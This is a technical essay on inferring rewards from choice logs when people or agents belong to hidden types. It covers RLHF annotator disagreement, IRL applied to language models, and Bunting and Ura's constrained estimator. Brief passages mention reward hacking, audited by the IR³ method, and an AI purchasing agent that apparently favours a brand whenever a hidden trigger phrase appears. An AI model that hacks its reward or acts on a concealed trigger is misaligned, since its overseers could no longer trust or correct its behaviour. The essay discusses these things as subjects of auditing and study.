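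Rawat and Rust report that Lee and colleagues estimated the model on the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. Rawat and Rust don't say how large the errors were. Such a prediction is much better evidence than a good fit to the original log, but the difficulty of the test depends on what the experiment changed. If it only raised or lowered rewards by known amounts, a model with the wrong anchor could also have predicted the change accurately. Changing what follows each choice would have tested the anchor too.

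Simulations suggest that the effects of changes in transitions are harder to predict than those of changes in rewards. In econirl's test on artificial readers with two types, 61 states and 20 reward features, its version of the estimator assigns 89.5 per cent of records to the right type. The worst loss from relying on the estimated rewards is 0.014 after a change in rewards and 0.119 after a change in transitions, about eight times as much. The estimator doesn't maximize a likelihood, so it produces no standard errors, and users can't easily tell how precise its estimates are.

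Lee also studied changes in waiting times directly, with Vineet Kumar and K. Sudhir, in *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, which uses a natural experiment on an American fiction platform with 10,000 series and more than a million users. Shorter waits increased reading. Moderate cuts in waiting time could raise revenue. Drastic cuts could reduce paid reading, although in some series they led loyal readers to pay more. This pattern would be hard to explain with a model that has only one type of reader.

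### Annotators who disagree

AI developers often learn rewards from comparisons instead of logs of everyday behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two replies and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model to their answers and then trains the language model to produce replies that score highly. The usual Bradley–Terry model makes the probability of preferring reply A to reply B equal to

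exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the softmax rule for a one-step choice between two actions. Annotators with different tastes are hidden types, and a single fitted reward combines their preferences in an unusual way.

Suppose 70 per cent of annotators mildly like jokes, so a joke adds 1 to a reply's reward, and the other 30 per cent hate them, so a joke subtracts 4. The average effect is −0.5. But the first group picks the joking reply 73 per cent of the time and the second group 2 per cent, which gives a pooled rate of 52 per cent. A single reward function fitted to this rate gives jokes a positive weight of 0.07. If a joke subtracted 40 for the second group instead of 4, the weight would fall only to 0.05, because that group already rejects almost every joking reply.

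The fitted reward comes from averaging probabilities and converting the result back into a reward, so strong feelings count for less than they would in an average of rewards. It is unclear whether they should count for more, because the 4 could mean either that the second group feels strongly or that its members answer more consistently. This is the same ambiguity between rewards and temperatures as before.

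Numerical outcomes behave differently. *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Latent Heterogeneity* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop that offers each customer a coupon and sees how much the customer spends. Two hidden groups respond differently to coupons, and the chance of belonging to each depends on the customer's recorded features. If that chance were the same for everyone, a single linear reward would give the right average spending. Because it varies, a single reward is biased, and an algorithm using it loses a constant amount per customer on average, however long it runs.

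Their own algorithm starts with random coupons and works in batches, each twice as long as the last. Before each batch, it estimates both groups' rewards from the previous batch and treats every new customer as a member of the likelier group. Its loss per customer shrinks towards zero relative to a shop that knows both rewards and also classifies customers by their likelier group. Some loss per customer always remains relative to a shop that knows every customer's actual group, because the features don't fully determine the group.

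A shop could do better than the easier of these benchmarks without knowing the groups. If a customer has a 55 per cent chance of being in a group that spends $1 more with coupon A, and a 45 per cent chance of being in one that spends $10 more with coupon B, the shop should offer B. The benchmark assumes it offers A, the better coupon for the more likely group. An assistant would make the same mistake if it guessed a user's type and then acted as if the guess were certain.

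**Can comparisons reveal the types?** If each annotator makes only one comparison, the data show only how often annotators as a group prefer one reply to the other in each pair. Suppose half the annotators have one reward function and the other half have its exact opposite. Every pair then splits 50–50, whatever the reward function is. A population evenly divided over jokes therefore looks the same as one evenly divided over length or one indifferent to everything, and adding more annotators or replies doesn't help.

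An even split between opposites is a special case. With unequal groups and enough replies, only one mixture may fit the pooled rates under the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, five replies give ten pooled rates, one for each pair, and two types have nine unknowns. But the inferred mixture would then depend on the exact shape of the softmax curve, and there is little reason to trust the curve that precisely.

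Repeated comparisons by the same person are much more informative. Suppose half the annotators in one population rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while a second population is evenly split between B, A, C and C, A, B. Every pooled pairwise rate is 50 per cent in both populations. However, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population, and nobody does in the second. Asking each annotator to compare A with B and B with C would reveal the difference, as would asking each to rank all three.

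With two types in general, three comparisons per annotator can be enough, by the same Hall and Zhou result that applied to three cola purchases. The types must differ on each comparison, each annotator's answers must be independent given their type, and the analyst must know which answers came from the same person. If a data set omits annotator identifiers, the analyst can't recover that last piece of information, even from millions of comparisons.

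### Rewards inferred from language models

A language model's output is also a record of choices. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the text with that token added. This is in some ways easier than studying people, because the analyst knows the transitions exactly and, with access to the model, can read the choice probabilities directly instead of estimating them from a log. As with people, though, the probabilities don't determine a unique reward, because their logarithm is itself a reward that fits perfectly.

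*Beyond Imitation* (2025) makes use of this connection. It concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to imitate example answers. Without discounting, the formula for rewards that fit the choices becomes

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When the analyst adds up the rewards over a whole answer, the values in the middle cancel, so the total is the log-probability of the answer plus the difference between the values at its two ends. Training a model to make the examples likely is therefore closely related to inferring a reward from them. *Beyond Imitation* proves that fine-tuning is equivalent to a simplified form of an existing IRL method, and extracts a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model. Its experiments use these rewards for further training, with four language models and four public instruction-following benchmarks.

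If a model only writes text, the choice of V matters little, because adding a token always has the same effect. The choice matters again when a model uses tools. A website may respond differently next month, and a reward that reflects its old responses may then predict the wrong behaviour.

Other researchers use IRL to audit models after RLHF. A model may learn to exploit flaws in its training reward, which is called reward hacking. *IR³* (2026) uses a separate neural network to reconstruct the objective that the model seems to have learned, then examines that network for features associated with hacking and tries to repair them. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative to RLHF, also implies a reward, but that reward is tied to the model's own log-probabilities, and *IR³* argues that it is hard to decompose.

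Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, concentrate on the pairs of texts that an inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. An ordinary logit already gives such pairs extra weight, since a pair it ranks wrongly by 3 units affects the fit about 20 times as much as one it ranks correctly by 3. Patel and colleagues increase that weight further, and find that retraining a model with the resulting reward works better than retraining it with a reward from standard IRL. This makes sense if the hard cases reflect subtle parts of a single objective. But if the pairs came from annotators or models with different objectives, some failures would be a sign of hidden types, and extra weight on them would pull the single reward toward conflicting objectives.

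These audits have an advantage over studies of people because researchers can train a model on a known reward and check whether IRL recovers it. This check is imperfect because the model may not have learned the objective it was trained on. Softmax also may not be the right theory of how a language model chooses. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) proposes models of how people infer one another's goals as a further benchmark, so that researchers can test an inferred reward under different assumptions about the chooser.

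### What a hidden type could be for an AI agent

An online marketplace where AI agents buy supplies for many companies might log the offers and purchases but not what determines each agent's choices. Several unlogged factors could act as a hidden type, and they would affect the logged choices in different ways.

- **A model version.** When a developer updates a model, many agents change on the same day. Treating the type as permanent would be wrong, but the date of the change is often visible in the log.
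- **A hidden instruction.** A company may have told its agent to prefer local suppliers. The instruction usually stays the same for a session, so the session plays the role of the person in a mixture model. The same account may have a different instruction tomorrow.
- **A trained goal.** If training has given a model a preference for one brand, every copy will have it. In a log from that model alone, there is no variation between types, and the preference is simply part of the reward. It becomes a type only when the log mixes several models.

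A goal that operates only in some situations is harder to infer. If an agent favours a brand whenever a certain phrase appears in the offer, but the log doesn't include the phrase, the agent will seem to switch types for no reason.

Long records of choices make it easier to infer an agent's hidden instructions. Suppose an agent chooses the cheaper of two offers 60 per cent of the time under one instruction and 50 per cent of the time under another. It takes about 150 choices on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct instruction. A reader with 30 chapters would not provide that many, but a busy purchasing agent might do so in a day.

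Those odds assume that choices are independent once the type is known. An agent that can see its earlier purchases may repeat them for consistency, which raises the old problem of telling taste from habit. Temperature is also a literal setting that operators can change when a language model samples its tokens, so two agents with the same model and instructions may differ only in that setting. An analyst who doesn't know the settings could mistake the more random agent for one with weaker preferences.

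An analyst who controls the agents can avoid much of this by running the same agent from the same state many times, resetting its memory each time. With a thousand runs, the analyst can estimate each choice probability for that agent's type to within about three percentage points, without pooling data or fitting a mixture model. This isn't possible with human readers, because their memory can't be reset after they read chapter 6.

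## Index invertibility and the constraints it puts on reward weights

If readers pay equally often for a chapter with a two-coin discount and for one with a bonus illustration, the illustration is probably worth about two coins to them. An analyst can infer this without solving any reader's decision problem, which leaves one fewer weight to search for. All the equations Bunting and Ura use come from comparisons like this. But equal choice rates don't always mean equal rewards, because readers also consider what comes next and the log combines different types of reader.

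### Choices without a future

Suppose a reader cares only about the immediate reward. Let z be the list of recorded features of a state, such as the discount and the number of illustrations. Paying has reward θ·z + ε, where the weighted sum θ·z = θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … is the reward index and ε is the shock. Not paying has reward 0. The reader pays whenever θ·z + ε is positive, so a higher index means a higher chance of paying, and two states with equal chances of paying must have equal indices.

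An analyst who knew that the shocks had the logit form could go further by converting each payment rate into log odds and regressing the log odds on the features, as Joseph Berkson proposed in 1955. Other shock distributions need other conversions, and the analyst seldom knows which one is right. The choice doesn't matter for two states with equal payment rates, since any conversion gives both the same number.

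*Simple Estimators for Invertible Index Models* (Ahn, Ichimura and colleagues, 2018) builds an estimator on this idea. It first estimates the choice probabilities in each state without an economic model, for instance by averaging over similar states. It then compares pairs of observations, counts those with nearly equal probabilities most heavily, and finds the reward weights θ for which the indices within those pairs differ least. A standard matrix calculation gives θ without a search. The estimator recovers only the relative sizes of the weights, so one of them has to be set to 1.

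The method also works for choices among several actions, each with its own index. For this case, Ahn and colleagues rely on an earlier result that each set of choice probabilities corresponds to exactly one set of indices if the shocks are independent of the features and can take any values. This property is called index invertibility because the function from indices to probabilities is invertible.

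### Holding the future fixed

When readers look ahead, two states can have the same payment rate and different rewards, because one of them may lead to better chapters.

Bunting and Ura deal with this by comparing only states with the same future. Their transition index, δ·z, consists of one or more weighted sums of the features that, together with the action, are enough to predict the next state. For example, if the app draws a new discount at random for every chapter, today's discount doesn't help predict the next state, so the index leaves it out. The log records the transitions, so the analyst can estimate δ without knowing anything about rewards.

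A model has index invertibility if, for any two possible states z and z̃ with δ·z = δ·z̃,

π(z) = π(z̃) exactly when θ·z = θ·z̃

where π is the list of choice probabilities. With two actions, the proof is short. Let not paying be the anchor, with reward 0.

1. The reader pays when θ·z + ε + D(z) is positive. Here D(z) is the discounted value of the future after paying, minus the discounted value of the future after not paying.
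2. D depends on the state only through the next state's probabilities, and these depend only on δ·z. Two states with the same transition index therefore have the same D.
3. With D fixed, the chance of paying is the chance that ε exceeds −θ·z − D. If ε can take any value, this chance rises strictly with θ·z.
4. The chances in the two states are therefore equal if the reward indices are equal, and unequal if they are not.

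The proof requires only that D be the same in both states, so the analyst doesn't have to compute it. The proof therefore works for any discount factor and any shock distribution with full support. It also works for problems that end, such as a 30-chapter story, as long as the analyst compares decisions made at the same stage.

Suppose the log has three features: the discount in coins, the number of bonus illustrations, and whether the reader is in the middle of a story arc (1) or not (0). The app draws the first two afresh for every decision, so only the third predicts the next state. The log shows the same payment rate in states (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Since both have the same third feature, their reward indices must be equal:

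2θ₁ + θ₃ = θ₂ + θ₃

The third weight cancels, leaving θ₂ = 2θ₁, so the analyst has to search for two unknowns instead of three.

The table shows why the third feature has to match. Its values come from the softmax rule with true weights of 0.5, 1 and −1.5, assuming that paying raises the value of the reader's future by 1 in the middle of an arc and by 0 otherwise.

| State | Reward index | Future gain from paying | Log odds of paying | Pays |
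|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| (0, 1, 1) | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |

All three states have the same payment rate. An analyst who matched the first state with the last would set 2θ₁ + θ₃ equal to θ₁ and conclude that being in the middle of an arc lowers the reward by the value of one coin, when it actually lowers it by three. Readers put up with these duller chapters to find out how the arc ends, and the analyst would mistake part of that motive for enjoyment of the chapter.

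Rewards that differ only by β · E[h(s′)] − h(s) fit the log equally well, so matching can't separate them. The first term is the same in both matched states, and the second is the same for both actions.

### The model with hidden types

Bunting and Ura prove that the property also holds in a larger model with several actions and hidden types. The reward of action a, including the shock, is

θ(a)·z + f(δ_u·z, a, λ) + ε(a)

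The first part is linear, and its weights θ(a) are the same for everyone. The hidden type λ acts in the second part, where the function f can have any shape but can depend on the features only through the sums δ_u·z. In the simplest case, f is a constant for each type, such as a general willingness to pay for chapters. If types also differ in how much they mind the price, price has to go into f.

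Matched states must be the same in everything that enters f and everything that predicts the next state. From here on, δ·z stands for both. An analyst who puts price into f can therefore compare only states with the same price, and these comparisons give no equation for any common weight on price.

The full list of assumptions is long:

- The decision-maker picks from a finite list of actions to maximize the expected discounted reward, and knows the transition probabilities.
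- The three parts of the reward add up, and all types have the same θ(a).
- One action is an anchor, for which both θ(a) and f are zero.
- Each action has its own shock, and the shocks can take any combination of values. They are new in each period and independent of the features, the type and everything in the past.
- The next features depend only on the action and the transition index. Neither the type nor the shock affects them directly.
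- The type either stays fixed or changes on its own. Its next value depends on its current value, but not on the features or the action.
- The rules are the same in every period.
- The type is independent of the first recorded features.

The assumption about how types change rules out some ordinary cases. It allows a reader's hidden budget to rise with a new job, but not to shrink because the reader has just paid for 40 chapters.

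Bunting and Ura don't state the last assumption among their conditions for this model, but they use it in their derivation to split the joint distribution of types and first states into separate factors, and they impose it in their simulations. The assumption fails when the first state recorded in the log already reflects the user's type, which is known as the initial-conditions problem.

The assumption about shocks also rules out a spread, σ, that varies with the features. Choices depend on the ratio of the index to σ, so if σ varies too, equal choices no longer imply equal indices. Khan and Tamer (2018), in *Discussion of “Simple Estimators for Invertible Index Models”*, simulated this problem for the static estimator. With a constant spread, the typical error in a weight whose true value was 1 fell from 0.66 with 100 observations to 0.14 with 800. When the spread depended on the features,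 the error fell only from 8.4 to 3.7 over the same sample sizes. A dynamic model has the same weakness because it compares matched states in the same way.

### Why the proof survives averaging

The log doesn't show users' types, so the analyst has to work with pooled choice probabilities. With two actions, these still rise with the reward index. Suppose two states have the same δ·z, but the second has a higher index. For each type, f and the value of the future are the same in both states, so users of that type choose the action more often in the second. Since this holds for every type, it also holds for the average.

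For example, suppose half of readers are payers with f = 0 and half are waiters with f = −3, and, to simplify the arithmetic, that neither group looks ahead. When the common index rises from 0 to 1, the payment rate rises from 50 to 73 per cent among payers, from 5 to 12 per cent among waiters, and from 27 to 43 per cent overall. Common weights are essential here because if an illustration attracted payers and put waiters off, the two changes could cancel, and the pooled rate could stay the same while the reward changed for everyone.

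With several actions, a change in the features can raise some indices and lower others, so it isn't obvious that any particular choice probability has to change. Bunting and Ura look at the action whose index rises least or falls most between the two states. Suppose the index for paying rises by 1, the index for waiting rises by 0.3, and exit is the anchor, with its index fixed at 0. Exit's index then falls relative to both of the others. Some combinations of shocks that used to make exit the best choice no longer do, and no new ones make it the best. Since the shocks can take any values, the lost combinations have positive probability, and every type exits less often.

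The same reasoning applies whenever at least one index changes. Because the anchor's index is fixed, the action whose index falls most (or the anchor, if none falls) loses value relative to at least one other action and gains relative to none. Its probability falls for every type and therefore on average. If all the pooled probabilities are equal in two matched states, none of the indices can have changed.

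This argument holds only if both states have the same mix of types. The pooled choice probability must therefore be averaged over the whole population, and that average can differ from the frequency in the log. Suppose 1,000 readers, half of them payers and half waiters, start at the same chapter. Payers pay for it 80 per cent of the time and waiters 20 per cent. Paying leads to a cliffhanger with probability 0.8, and waiting leads to one with probability 0.2. Of the 500 readers who reach the cliffhanger, 340 are payers. If payers pay there 60 per cent of the time and waiters 10 per cent, the logged payment rate is 44 per cent, while the average over the original population is 35 per cent.

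Bunting and Ura correct for this by weighting each record by the inverse of the probability of its recorded transitions. In the example, each reader who paid for the first chapter counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and each who waited counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The payers at the cliffhanger then have a total weight of 500, and so do the waiters. This gives the correct payment rate of 35 per cent, even though the analyst never learned who was a payer.

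The correction fails when an action makes a state impossible to reach. For example, no reader who waited can be in the state "paid for the previous chapter", so that state contains no such readers to reweight. The analyst can still use each person's first recorded choice, which needs no correction if types are independent of the first state, but this discards the rest of the record.

In an earlier version of the work, a chapter of Bunting (2021), *Essays on the Econometrics of Dynamic Discrete Choice*, Bunting and Ura called the property "index sufficiency" and covered only two actions. Their definition allowed the choice probability to be the plain frequency among people observed in a state. In the cliffhanger example, that frequency depends on how readers reached the state as well as on the reward index. The later definition removes this problem, but the probabilities take more work to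 estimate.

### From matched pairs to a matrix

Each matched pair of states gives an equation θ·d = 0, where d = z − z̃ is the difference between their features. A log may contain thousands of matched pairs, and many of their equations repeat one another. The constraint matrix combines these equations.

For a single pair, the products of the entries of d form a square table, with dᵢdⱼ in row i and column j. In the three-feature example, d = (2, −1, 0), and the rows of the table are (4, −2, 0), (−2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Multiplying the table by the weights gives 4θ₁ − 2θ₂ in the first row, −2θ₁ + θ₂ in the second and 0 in the third. The first two are zero exactly when θ₂ = 2θ₁, so the table puts the same constraint on the weights as the original equation.

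The constraint matrix C is the average of these tables over matched pairs:

C = E[ d dᵀ | π(z) = π(z̃) and δ·z = δ·z̃ ]

where z and z̃ are independent draws from the distribution of observed states, and d dᵀ is the table of products. To see that C sends the true weights to zero, multiply one table by θ. Row i gives dᵢ times θ·d. Index invertibility makes θ·d zero for every matched pair, so every row is zero, and an average of zeros is zero. Hence Cθ = 0.

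Averaging the equations doesn't lose any of their constraints on the weights. If other weights w satisfy Cw = 0, then the average of (w·d)² over matched pairs is also zero. A square is never negative, so w·d must be zero for essentially every pair.

With more than two actions, the analyst matches states on all the choice probabilities at once, and the same matrix maps each action's weights to zero. It also maps δ to zero, because matched states have the same transition index by construction, so the analyst can't determine the reward weights from the matrix. In the example, both the true weights (0.5, 1, −1.5) and the transition index (0, 0, 1) satisfy the constraints in C.

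Ahn and colleagues estimate the weights from the matrix alone, so the matrix must leave only one possible direction for the weights. Bunting and Ura can use a matrix that leaves many directions open, because they then choose among the remaining weights using a likelihood or some other criterion. Even one equation narrows that search.

### How many equations there are

The rank of C is the number of independent equations for each action's weights, which equals the number of independent directions in which matched states can differ.

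Continuous features provide such directions. Suppose there are two actions and nine features, which all affect the reward and can vary slightly and independently. Matched states must have the same reward index, which rules out one direction of change. If none of the features affects the transition index, the other eight directions remain and give eight equations for the nine weights. These equations fix the ratios between the weights, leaving only their common scale and sign undetermined.

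Each continuous sum in the transition index rules out one more direction, unless it duplicates a sum already held fixed. The table covers the case where individual features predict the next state, each in a different way.

| Continuous features that predict the next state | Independent equations for the nine weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 |

If eight of the nine features predict the next state, matched states constrain the reward weights no better than if all nine did, because they agree on those eight features and equal choice probabilities then force them to agree on the ninth. However, the count that matters is the number of weighted sums that predict the next state, rather than the number of features in them. If eight features predict the next state only through a single weighted sum, they rule out only one direction in which matched states can differ.

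More actions also mean fewer equations per action, because each action other than the anchor has its own reward index to hold fixed. With three actions and no predictive continuous features, there are typically seven equations for each of two sets of nine weights, which leaves four unknowns instead of one. With ten actions there would be nine reward indices, and no equations would remain if these were all independent.

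Bunting and Ura prove a general version of this count as a lower bound. The rank is at least the number of continuous features minus the number of independent index directions in which those features vary. When the transition index is discrete, the rank is at least the number of continuous features minus the number of actions other than the anchor.

**A single continuous feature.** With one continuous feature and eleven discrete ones, that bound guarantees no equations. Bunting and Ura's other main result on the rank shows that there can be as many as eleven equations. The result adapts an argument by Joel Horowitz and Wolfgang Härdle, in which the continuous feature compensates for changes in the discrete ones.

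Suppose an illustration is worth two coins, and discounts vary continuously between 0 and 3 coins. A chapter with an illustration and a discount of 0.5 coins has the same reward index as one with no illustration and a discount of 2.5 coins. The analyst can find this match in the log and learn the value of an illustration relative to a discount. If discounts never exceeded one coin, there would be no match, because no discount could make up for a missing illustration.

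Formally, the indices must have the same range of possible values whatever the discrete features are. This condition is stronger than the example needs, since discounts between 0 and 3 coins give ranges that overlap but are not identical. The discrete features must also vary independently enough that none of them is redundant.

The condition also applies to the transition index. If being in the middle of an arc predicts the next state, fixing that feature also fixes the transition index, so the index no longer has the same range as in the whole population. The analyst can still apply the argument separately to states in the middle of an arc and to other states, which gives equations for the remaining features but none for the position in the arc.

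**Only discrete features.** The exact match between discrete states in the three-feature example was a coincidence. If an illustration were worth 1.9 coins and discounts came only in whole coins, no two different states in the middle of an arc would match. An analyst could accept approximate matches, but with discrete features these don't improve as the log grows.

Khan and Tamer illustrate the problem with two features that each take the values −1 and 1. The second has a known weight of 1, and the order of the four choice probabilities shows only that the first weight is between 0 and 1. Matching states whose probabilities differ by less than 0.2 still gives a single estimate. They print it as −1.25 because of an arithmetic slip. Since the four states are equally common, the two matches they describe give 0.5, which is inside the range, but the log supports it no better than 0.1 or 0.9.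 Their simulations are more convincing. With discrete features, the matching estimator's average error stayed near −0.87 as the sample grew from 100 to 800.

They suggest using the order of the probabilities instead. If readers pay more often in state (2, 0, 1) than in state (0, 1, 1), then 2θ₁ must be greater than θ₂. In one of Khan and Tamer's simulations with discrete features, where the true weight was 1.25, an estimator based on order gave a range from 1 to 1.5. Bunting and Ura conjecture that such inequalities could extend their method to logs without continuous features. An inequality would shrink the region to search, but it wouldn't remove an unknown as an equation does. The reading app has 600 discrete states, so inequalities may be the only constraints available.

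### When every feature predicts the future

An analyst can make index invertibility hold in any model by putting every feature in the transition index separately. Two states with the same transition index are then the same state, so they have the same choice probabilities and the same reward index. Every difference d is therefore zero, C is a matrix of zeros, and the property doesn't constrain the weights, because any θ satisfies Cθ = 0.

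Rust's bus model is like this, since its only feature, mileage, predicts next month's mileage. We also couldn't derive the equation in the reading example if discounts and illustrations each came in runs of several chapters. A reader with a two-coin discount today would then expect another one tomorrow, and a reader with an illustration would expect more illustrations. Equal payment rates could reflect those expectations, so they would no longer show that the illustration is worth two coins now.

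The two-action proof, however, depends only on the difference between the futures that follow the two actions. Bunting uses this in the dissertation version, where the transition index has to account only for the difference between the two sets of transition probabilities. If the action doesn't affect what happens next, that difference is zero, and the analyst doesn't have to hold anything fixed on account of the future, even if today's features predict tomorrow's perfectly.

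Features that never change can be another exception, and Bunting and Ura's main example depends on this exception. In that example, a fast-food chain decides each period whether to open another outlet in a local market. Its profit from opening one depends on nine continuous features of the market, such as population and unemployment, the number of outlets it already has there, and a hidden market type. The nine features are fixed for each market, so they predict their own future values perfectly. A transition index that predicted the whole next state would therefore have to include all nine, and no equations would be left.

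The nine features affect current and future profits only through one weighted sum. The chain therefore faces the same decision in two markets with the same sum, number of outlets and type, and it opens outlets at the same rate in both. A higher sum makes opening an outlet now more valuable, but it also makes later openings more valuable, which gives the chain some reason to wait. However, an outlet opened now can replace at most one later opening, and the chain discounts the extra profit from that one. A higher sum therefore still makes opening now more attractive, and the chain does it more often.

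Matching markets on the number of outlets and the rate of new openings is therefore enough. The matrix has ten rows, one for each market feature and one for the number of outlets. It sends both the reward weights and the transition index to zero, so its rank can't exceed eight, and the nine continuous features guarantee that it is at least eight. The nine market weights are therefore known up to a common multiple. The two weights that describe how costs depend on existing outlets are unrestricted, because matched markets always have the same number of outlets. The analyst has to search over only three parameters instead of eleven.

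## The constrained estimator and its measured savings

An analyst has only an estimate of the constraint matrix, so the equations it gives are slightly wrong. The true weights won't satisfy them exactly, and a search confined to weights that do will stop a little way from the best fit. Bunting and Ura (2023), in *Faster estimation of dynamic discrete choice models using index sufficiency*, therefore use the constraints only to get close to the answer, and drop them for the last few steps. Later versions of the paper keep this design:

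1. Estimate the pooled choice probabilities in each observed state, without an economic model.
2. Build the constraint matrix from pairs of observations with the same transition index and nearly the same choice probabilities.
3. Set the matrix's smallest eigenvalues to zero.
4. Take an existing estimator, such as one that maximizes a mixture likelihood, and find the best-fitting weights among those that satisfy the constraints.
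5. From there, take a few Newton steps towards the weights that fit best without the constraints.

The existing estimator in step 4, run without constraints, is the target. The method aims to reproduce its answer in less time.

### From noisy matches to usable equations

Two estimated choice probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so step 2 accepts near matches and gives closer ones more weight. In the program Bunting and Ura use, a pair counts only if its probabilities differ by less than a chosen bandwidth. A pair half a bandwidth apart gets 56 per cent of the weight of an exact match. The matrix is the weighted average of the product tables d dᵀ.

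Near matches create a problem that step 3 has to fix. In the reading example, where an illustration is worth two coins, exact matches give the rows (4, −2) and (−2, 1) for discounts and illustrations. With near matches, the rows might be (4.1, −1.9) and (−1.9, 1.1). The only weights the second matrix sends to zero are (0, 0), so an analyst who took it literally would conclude that readers value neither discounts nor illustrations.

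The eigenvalues show which equations to keep, because each one measures how much matched states differ in a particular direction. For the noisy matrix they are 5.02 and 0.18. Matched states really do differ in the first direction, while the second eigenvalue comes from imperfect matching. Setting it to zero leaves one equation, which gives an illustration a value of 2.06 coins. Ahn and colleagues stop at about this point, since their estimate of the weights is itself an eigenvector of such a matrix.

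With larger matrices, the analyst needs a rule for which eigenvalues count as small. Bunting and Ura prove that a cutoff gives the right number of equations in large samples if it shrinks towards zero more slowly than the error in the matrix. Their result doesn't determine which cutoff to use with 500 markets.

To impose the equations, the program treats some weights as known combinations of the rest and searches only over the rest, so the code for the target estimator hardly has to change. If C = QR, with Q orthonormal, and the r nonzero rows of R split into [R₁ R₂] with R₁ square and invertible, then r of the weights equal −R₁⁻¹R₂ times the rest. This formula replaces the one in the 2024 appendix, which can't be computed because it would multiply an 8-by-8 matrix by a 2-by-2 one.

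### Why a few Newton steps are enough

A Newton step uses the slope and curvature of the likelihood at the current weights to fit a quadratic, then moves to the quadratic's peak. Near a smooth peak of the likelihood, each step roughly squares the remaining distance, so a gap of 0.1 becomes about 0.01, then 0.0001, apart from constant factors.

Bunting and Ura's main theorem applies this to their estimator. After L Newton steps, the gap between its estimate and the target's is at most of the order of

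max(error in the constraint matrix, 1/√n) to the power 2^L

where n is the number of people or markets in the log. The term 1/√n is there because the target estimate has sampling error, so it wouldn't satisfy even the exact constraints.

Suppose the error in the estimated matrix falls only as n to the power −1/5. With 10,000 markets, the error is about 0.16. One Newton step reduces the gap between the two estimators to about 0.025, which is still more than the typical sampling error of 0.01. A second step reduces it to 0.0006, which is small enough to ignore. If the matrix error falls faster than n to the power −1/4, one step is enough.

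The theorem requires index invertibility, a matrix with the right number of equations, and a smooth likelihood that has a unique maximum with definite curvature. It also applies only to large samples. In a small sample, the constrained search may end so far from the maximum that the quadratic approximates the likelihood poorly and the Newton steps do not lead to the maximum.

The estimator has the same sampling error as its target, so it is no more precise. Stopping after step 4 leaves fewer weights free, but this doesn't improve precision if the model is right and the log is large. The constraints come from the same log, and maximum likelihood already uses all the information it contains about the weights.

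### Simulated store openings

Bunting and Ura based their test on a 2005 study by Otto Toivanen and Michael Waterson of the two largest fast-food chains in Britain, which covered 422 local markets from 1991 to 1995. The simulation has one chain. In each period and market, the chain decides whether to open another store. Opening one when it already has N stores there is worth

λ + θ·W − 0.5·N − 0.5·(1 if N = 0) − ε

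and not opening is worth 0. W holds nine features of the market, drawn independently between 0 and 1. Their weights run from −0.6 to 0.5. The hidden market type λ is 1 in 63 per cent of markets and 0.1 in the rest, and ε is a normally distributed cost shock. The discount factor is 0.95, and every market starts with no stores.

The gap of 0.9 between the types is about three times the standard deviation of the nine features' combined contribution. An analyst who ignored the types would miss the largest source of lasting differences between markets.

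The eight constraints leave three of the 11 reward parameters to search over. Bunting and Ura simulated eight periods in 100, 200, 350 and 500 markets, with 100 data sets of each size. One of their two targets uses a fixed grid of 21 candidate types, and the other fits two types by expectation-maximization (EM). The table gives the average computing time in minutes, including the Newton steps.

| Markets | Fixed grid, target | Fixed grid, constrained | EM, target | EM, constrained |
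|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 188.9 | 6.9 | 169.2 | 8.8 |
| 200 | 370.0 | 13.8 | 341.4 | 19.8 |
| 350 | 652.9 | 24.4 | 565.2 | 35.1 |
| 500 | 928.3 | 35.3 | 752.3 | 49.2 |

At 500 markets, the constraints cut the computing time for the fixed-grid estimate from more than 15 hours to 35 minutes, a factor of 26. They speed up EM by a factor of 15, down from 19 at 100 markets. The hours saved grow with the sample, but the speedup factor doesn't.

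### Where the time goes

Part of the saving comes from running fewer searches. Mixture likelihoods can have several peaks, so Bunting and Ura run the search from many starting points. They draw two random starts per free parameter and add one central guess, which makes 23 starts for the 11 parameters of the unconstrained model and seven for the three parameters of the constrained one. Trying every combination of 11 values per parameter would take about 285 billion starts without the constraints and 1,331 with them.

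| At 500 markets | Fixed grid | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per start, unconstrained | 40.4 | 32.7 |
| Minutes per start, constrained | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Minutes for the Newton steps | 6.3 | 0.4 |

The rule of two starts per parameter therefore makes the constrained search 3.3 times as fast. The rest of the gain comes from faster individual searches, which are about 10 times as fast for the fixed grid and 4.7 times as fast for EM. Bunting and Ura call the time spent on Newton steps negligible. This is true for EM, but the steps take 18 per cent of the total time for the fixed grid.

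The rule is reasonable because a larger space needs more starts to cover it, but the results don't show how many starts either search needed to find the highest peak. If both searches used seven starts, the savings would be factors of 8 and 4.7. An analyst with enough processors to run all the starts at once would also cut elapsed time by only these factors.

The random starts may exaggerate that gain too. They lie up to five units from the central guess in each direction, although no true weight is larger than 0.6. A search can therefore start far from the true weights, for example with a weight of 4 on unemployment. The typical start is also about twice as far from the centre with 11 parameters as with three.

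The unconstrained estimators are also slow for the size of the problem. Both solve the chain's decision problem in full for each trial set of weights. The EM algorithm of Arcidiacono and Miller can avoid this by using estimated choice probabilities, but Bunting and Ura's version doesn't. Computing time rises in proportion to the number of markets, which suggests the program solves each market's problem separately. With 500 markets and 21 candidate types, it would have to solve 10,500 problems for each trial set of weights.

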